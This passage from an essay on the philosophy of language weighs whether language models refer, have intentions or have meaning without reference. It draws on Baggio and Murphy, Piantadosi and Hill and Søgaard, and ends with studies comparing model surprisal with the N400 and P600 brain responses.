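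It is less clear that a model's design preserves reference rather than just patterns of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, whose speakers produce text with the same statistics. A model trained on this text would plausibly end up identical to one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of text, not its meaning. An externalist could answer that Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth are identical too, yet their words refer to different liquids. Koch needs this answer, but it works only if a model's place at the end of a chain of communication is enough for it to refer, even though the model would not register any difference in meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the idea that the names models produce belong to human chains of communication, but maintains that models' outputs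 can still have meaning and be true or false.

New names are another difficulty. If a model describes a new chess opening and gives it a name that appears nowhere in its training text, there is no chain for the model to continue. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this the novel reference problem. They also compare models to photocopiers, whose copies get their meaning from the originals, but no original contains the new name. Koch suggests that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, and that users could then start using it. This is plausible for the users, who can intend to call the opening by that name. But without attributing an intention to the model, it is harder to say whether the name referred to anything before users adopted it.

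### Bats and software agents

Much of the argument therefore depends on whether models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that words have no meaning without intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume that she means the equipment. Yet what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

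The intentions they require can be simple enough for children to have, and speakers don't have to be able to describe them. Roughly, the speaker's thought only has to explain what they say. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even these intentions. Their reasons are that training teaches models only to predict tokens, that many tokens are not meaningful units, and that the token for "bat" is the same for the animal and the equipment. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because a model's internal vectors change as it processes the surrounding words, as BERT's do for words with several senses.

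Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Baggio and Murphy about intentions, but they accept the externalist premise that speakers can refer without knowing what determines reference. They also reject one form of internalism, the view that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. They argue that an electronic circuit can produce the pattern of outputs that defines "and" without meaning "and", because the pattern could equally represent lights going on and off. They set aside Chomsky's internalism because it seems to lead to their conclusion anyway.

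The claim about intentions is harder to take for granted with the AI agents of 2026, which pursue long tasks and message people along the way. Suppose an agent is repairing a program and writes to the program's maintainer, "The error is in the date parser. Can you confirm?" The maintainer replies that the error is somewhere else, and the agent changes its plan. A natural explanation of the message is that the agent wanted the maintainer to check the date parser. If a state inside the agent represents the date parser and explains why the agent wrote the message, the agent comes close to having the simple kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe.

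Baggio and Murphy could reply that the agent is only playing a character with intentions. This reply is less convincing if the supposed pretence guides the agent's actions through hours of work. Still, the ability to act is not enough for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that connecting a language model to a robot's body does not by itself give it any new power to refer. They think it matters whether a system's internal states "have been selected for carrying information that guides successful behavior". An agent whose training rewarded it for completing tasks with real files and programs might meet this condition.

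Agents are relevant to whether language models have intentions and world models, but not to whether words themselves refer. If Strawson is right that only speakers refer, an agent's words do not refer, but the agent might, which would still contradict Baggio and Murphy's conclusion. Agents also complicate the question about "here", because an agent that writes "I've saved the file here" may be working in a particular folder, even if it isn't in any particular room.

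### A "valid" claim about words that cannot refer

Baggio and Murphy make two statements that seem to conflict. Early in the preprint, they restrict Mandelkern and Linzen's claim to a narrow class of words and write, "Thus qualified, their claim is valid". Later they deny that models or their words can refer at all.

The statements are compatible if the first one means that names in a model's output would refer if externalism were true. Baggio and Murphy examine how much externalism could explain before they attack it, which fits this reading. But the first statement does not read as a conditional, and they give an additional reason to accept it, that people need to be able to call a model's statements true or false. Near the end, they say that readers want "electron" in an AI's summary to refer to electrons, but that their general doubts about reference make this difficult to accept. They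 seem to conclude that the word does not refer, and they propose that the summary is about electrons in a weaker sense.

Baggio and Murphy's treatment of Luke has a similar problem. They agree that his "Peano" refers to Peano, although they want to describe this differently, but later say that his words do not refer. They also suspect that neither humans nor machines can generally achieve "referential contact with the external world". If that is right, models are no worse than people in this respect. The remaining difference is that Luke can use a name to refer, because he has intentions and a mind that connects language to the world. Baggio and Murphy say that models "patently" cannot form communicative intentions, but they offer little evidence for this.

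## Whether language models have meaning or understanding without reference

Suppose a language model summarises some physics articles and writes "Electrons have a negative charge". Readers will want to call this sentence true. But if neither the model nor its words can refer to electrons, something else must connect the sentence to its subject. Baggio and Murphy propose that the summary is still about electrons, in a sense of "about" that does not require reference.

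### Text about electrons

Baggio and Murphy first consider whether a simulacrum, rather than the model itself, could refer. A simulacrum is a character that a model plays in a conversation. The idea comes from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chatbots as playing characters with intentions and other mental states. Baggio and Murphy think a simulacrum is a better candidate than the model for membership in a linguistic community, since people converse with the character. They also consider it a better candidate than a character in a science fiction novel. Electrons in the novel may have properties that real electrons lack, so readers can assess that character's claims only within the story. A simulacrum, however, makes claims about the actual world. Still, Baggio and Murphy doubt that a simulacrum can refer, because it has no more mental structure than the model that supports it.

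Baggio and Murphy try to resolve this problem by appealing to aboutness. On their view, a model's output has the same subject matter it would have if a human had written it. They add that aboutness suits models better than reference does, because models can identify the topics of texts, and one can explain this ability by the models' internal states without comparing them to human minds.

The proposal is supposed to let readers call a model's statements true or false, but to do that, a reader has to know what a sentence claims about its subject, not only what the subject is. "Electrons have a negative charge" and "Electrons have a positive charge" are both about electrons, but only the first is true. The question "Do electrons have a charge?" is also about electrons, and it is neither true nor false.

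A stronger version would give the output both the subject matter and the truth value it would have if a human had written it. "Peano taught in Bologna" would then be false, as Baggio and Murphy want. But they hold that people have overlapping I-languages rather than a shared language, so its truth value could depend on which human we imagine writing it. The stronger version therefore doesn't resolve their worry that if a model's output means nothing to the model, readers can assess it only "in an arena of competing interpreters and interpretations".

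By this test, the ants' trail is also about Peano, because if a human had written "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the sentence would have been about Peano, and false. Baggio and Murphy could exclude the ants by appealing to the internal states that allow a model to identify topics, since ants have no states that track Peano. But then the model's internal states help make its text about electrons, and an internalist has to explain why that isn't a kind of meaning.

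### Postage stamps and conceptual roles

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models can have meaning without reference. They were replying to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, which they think assumes, but doesn't show, that meaning depends on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such things exist. They can also reason that the King of San Francisco would presumably live in the Presidio. Baggio and Murphy make the same point with their emperor of Kansas, so they can't object that a model's words are meaningless just because those words don't refer to anything.

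Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. A country could make stamps out of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People learn the term without considering all these possibilities. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered, so the concept depends on those of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

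According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can say little about what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass aren't meaningless.

A model might learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention a theorem that the geometry of a system with several changing quantities can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one of them over time. The theorem is only an analogy here, since nobody has shown that text and thought meet its conditions. A 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They found that a model trained on text, without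 images, had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for "water" but not for "justice". On this view, the octopus has some parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, such as what one looks like. They also think that models can have intentions of a sort. They count it as a semantic intention if a sentence comes from an internal representation of what it means, and they think models probably plan implicitly what to write. Baggio and Murphy require more than this, namely an intention to convey something to a hearer.

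Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who reject this defence of models, note that conceptual role theory applies most naturally to logical words such as "and", which do not refer to things in the world. The role of "and" consists of rules such as inferring A from "A and B". An obvious worry about other words is that the same pattern of relations could fit more than one subject. But this worry is awkward for an internalist, because it could also apply to patterns of brain activity.

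### The missing cognitive systems

Baggio and Murphy do not discuss Piantadosi and Hill in their preprint, but they begin to answer them. They write that current models lack the cognitive systems needed to "constrain and infuse key aspects of meaning" into enough expressions. They view a word as an instruction to systems for thought, planning and reasoning. For a person, "stamp" is connected to "letter", but it can also prompt a plan to visit the post office or a guess about why someone is asking for a stamp. If nothing in a model can carry out such instructions, a network of relations between words leaves out much of what a word does.

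The disagreement is partly about whether these systems have to resemble human ones or only perform the same functions. Piantadosi and Hill argue that we can tell what a model's states mean only by examining how they relate to one another, not from the model's architecture or training data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a similar view to Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that research on models' internal representations should settle the question. Baggio and Murphy report no such research. Piantadosi and Hill conceded in 2022 that models could not simulate situations in which their own behaviour affects their surroundings. That claim is harder to maintain about agents that plan long tasks and adjust to the results of their actions.

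The three systems Baggio describes in *Meaning in the Brain* suggest a more specific answer, although he does not give it in the preprint, and applying them to language models is an inference. Conceptual roles resemble relational semantics, the system that links word meanings to each other. To work out whether the girl finished her letter, a reader also needs the second system, which builds discourse models. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li and colleagues as evidence that language models represent objects and situations and update these representations as a text goes on. If so, models may have something like the second system too, but it would take further work to find out whether they revise their interpretation of the story as readers do when they learn that coffee spilled on the paper.

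### An uncertain classification

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, groups Baggio and Murphy with Piantadosi and Hill as researchers who credit language models with inferential but not referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, for instance that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the connection between words and the world.

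Baggio and Murphy's text supports only half of this. They clearly deny that models refer, but they never say that models have inferential semantics, and their remark about missing cognitive systems suggests that models have little meaning of any kind. The most they grant models is aboutness, but Søgaard equates this with "weak referential semantics", a relation between words and some representation of the world. By that definition, Baggio and Murphy grant models a form of referential semantics, which contradicts his classification. He also cites them among philosophers who think that training on text is not enough for understanding. Their position seems to lie between denying models all semantics and granting them inferential semantics, two views that Søgaard thinks differ little.

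His standard for inferential semantics is also fairly low. A language model meets it if it has a "world model", which he defines as a broad network of concepts with interpretable relations between them. WordNet, a database of English words, can count as one. Baggio and Murphy could accept that language models contain such a network and still deny that the models understand anything.

Søgaard himself argues that models also have weak referential semantics. He points to bilingual dictionaries that researchers have built from models' word vectors without using any translated examples. This works because the vectors for different languages have similar arrangements. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "Tuesday" in the English vectors, the Italian equivalents will tend to have the same pattern, so a program can line up the two sets and read off translations. Similar methods can line up vectors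 from text with vectors from images.

A researcher can line up two sets of vectors even if the language model never uses the images, so the result doesn't show that the model connects its words to them. Søgaard replies that models do use the arrangement of their vectors to draw analogies, and that they perform better when this arrangement matches independent representations more closely. His argument should interest internalists because, in Baggio's account of reading, "the girl" picks out something in a representation of the story. If reference for humans can be a relation to a representation, it is less obvious that models have nothing similar.

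### "Largely parasitic on human meaning"

In his September 2025 encyclopedia entry *Meaning*, Baggio writes that AI systems can simulate understanding and intentional communication, but that their behaviour and internal states are currently "largely parasitic on human meaning". He leaves open whether future systems could develop these capacities.

Calling a model's meaning "parasitic" could mean that it depends on how people interpret the model's outputs, or that it comes from the human texts in the training data. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the first sense when they ask whether outputs can have meaning that is not parasitic on external interpretation. Baggio also applies the word to internal states, which users do not normally read, so he may have the second sense in mind. Yet Luke also got "Peano" from other people and still meant something by it. To distinguish Luke from a model, Baggio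 would have to say what people add to the words they inherit. In 2024, he and Murphy named intentions and models of the world.

The entry also states that meaning cannot be reduced to matching words to the world, to speakers' intentions or to patterns of usage. Many words refer to nothing, for example, which is also Piantadosi and Hill's starting point. Baggio writes that "meaning motivates use, not the other way around", which counts against the view that a model has learned meanings simply because it has learned how people use words. Piantadosi and Hill can agree with him, since they treat usage as evidence of the concepts that produced it.

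The encyclopedia entry is more cautious than the 2024 preprint, in which Baggio and Murphy wrote that models "patently" cannot form communicative intentions and called their own conclusions about reference fairly trivial. The entry uses the qualifiers "largely" and "currently", and mentions neural networks as a possible way to model real-world meaning and understanding. These differences aren't clear evidence that Baggio changed his mind, because an encyclopedia entry has to cover several views, this one concerns meaning rather than reference, and Baggio wrote it alone. The preprint also limited its remark about missing cognitive systems to current models.

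Baggio's NTNU page lists two further works on the subject. One is an article for the journal *Think*, "Machine language as somniloquy", whose title compares the output of generative AI to sleep-talking. The other is a 2026 book chapter with Matteo Radaelli, "Language and intelligence in minds and machines".

### What John began to do with the book

Baggio has also tested language models on sentences like "John began the book", which don't state the activity. His study of human readers used a similar sentence, "The journalist began the article". *Compositionality and Event Retrieval in Complement Coercion* (Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2025), which Baggio co-wrote, examined whether models can recover the missing event. The tests were in Norwegian, which has relatively little training text and whose verbs for beginning or finishing something vary a good deal in the constructions they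 allow.

The models had trouble coming up with plausible events and ranking them above less plausible ones. They also failed to use the way the parts of the sentence combine. Human readers can use both the structure of the sentence and what they know about books.

In *Context Effects on the Interpretation of Complement Coercion* (2025), the same researchers tested 17 models on sentences with and without helpful context. The context was either a subject that suggested a particular event, as "the novelist" might suggest writing, or a separate sentence before or after the critical one. Context generally improved performance, most of all for models that had struggled without it. Subjects and preceding sentences helped more than following sentences.

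These results suggest that the models relied on clues in the surrounding words more than on sentence structure. But they might have done badly because they had seen too little Norwegian. A person with weak Norwegian might also miss the implied event without lacking understanding in general. Models have improved greatly since these studies, but even one that named the right event every time might have learned only that "read" often occurs near "book". To find out whether it had combined the meanings, researchers would need to vary the structure while keeping such associations constant.

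### Surprisal and the N400

Another way to compare models with people is to ask whether the words that models find improbable also produce a larger N400. Surprisal measures how improbable a word is in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words).

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Earlier studies had found that models' surprisal correlates with the N400 in ordinary texts, but there expected words are usually also related to what came before.

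In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) used three German experiments that separate the two. They calculated surprisal with three models of 13 billion, 876 million and 176 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and compared it with recordings of the N400 and the later P600.

| Participants | Contexts compared | Larger N400 | Larger P600 |
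|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | He sharpened or ate "the axe", after stacking wood or watching a film was mentioned | For "ate", and for the film | For "ate" only |
| 26 | John opened "the menu" after entering a restaurant, leaving a restaurant or entering an apartment | For the apartment only | For leaving the restaurant and for the apartment |
| 30 | Someone dismissed, weighed or signed "the tourist", in a story that repeats "tourist" | No difference | Increasing from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed" |

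In the second experiment, the P600 for the apartment became clear only after a statistical correction, because the preceding N400 had partly hidden it.

The menu shows why surprisal can't explain both signals. For each participant, electrode and moment, Krieger and colleagues fitted the equation

voltage = β₀ + β₁ × surprisal + error.

"Menu" produced a larger N400 in the apartment context, so β₁ can't be zero at that time. It produced the same N400 in the contexts of entering and leaving the restaurant, so its surprisal must be the same in both. The equation then predicts the same P600 for both, but the P600 differed. One number per word therefore cannot fit this pattern, however good the language model is.

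The largest model gave "menu" a noticeably higher surprisal after John left the restaurant. That difference is sensible, since people seldom open a menu after leaving, but it predicts an N400 difference that the readers did not show. The smallest model's surprisal barely differed between the two contexts, so it matched the readers' N400 better. None of the models captured the P600 in this experiment. In the tourist experiment, they assigned higher surprisal to the implausible sentences but did not reproduce the stepwise increase.

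Surprisal was still a statistically significant predictor in almost every comparison. Krieger and colleagues think this is partly because models, especially small ones, respond to simple associations between words, as the N400 does. They argue that the P600 is a better measure of how unexpected a word is, and they expect stronger models to match it more closely.

A close match with the N400 is therefore a poor test of understanding. By that test, the smallest model would understand the restaurant story better than the largest, even though the largest was the one whose predictions reflected how odd it is to open a menu after leaving. Surprisal also reflects only a model's final predictions, and two systems can make the same predictions through different internal processes. Krieger and colleagues suggest looking inside the models, for example by comparing their early layers with the N400 and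 later layers with the P600.
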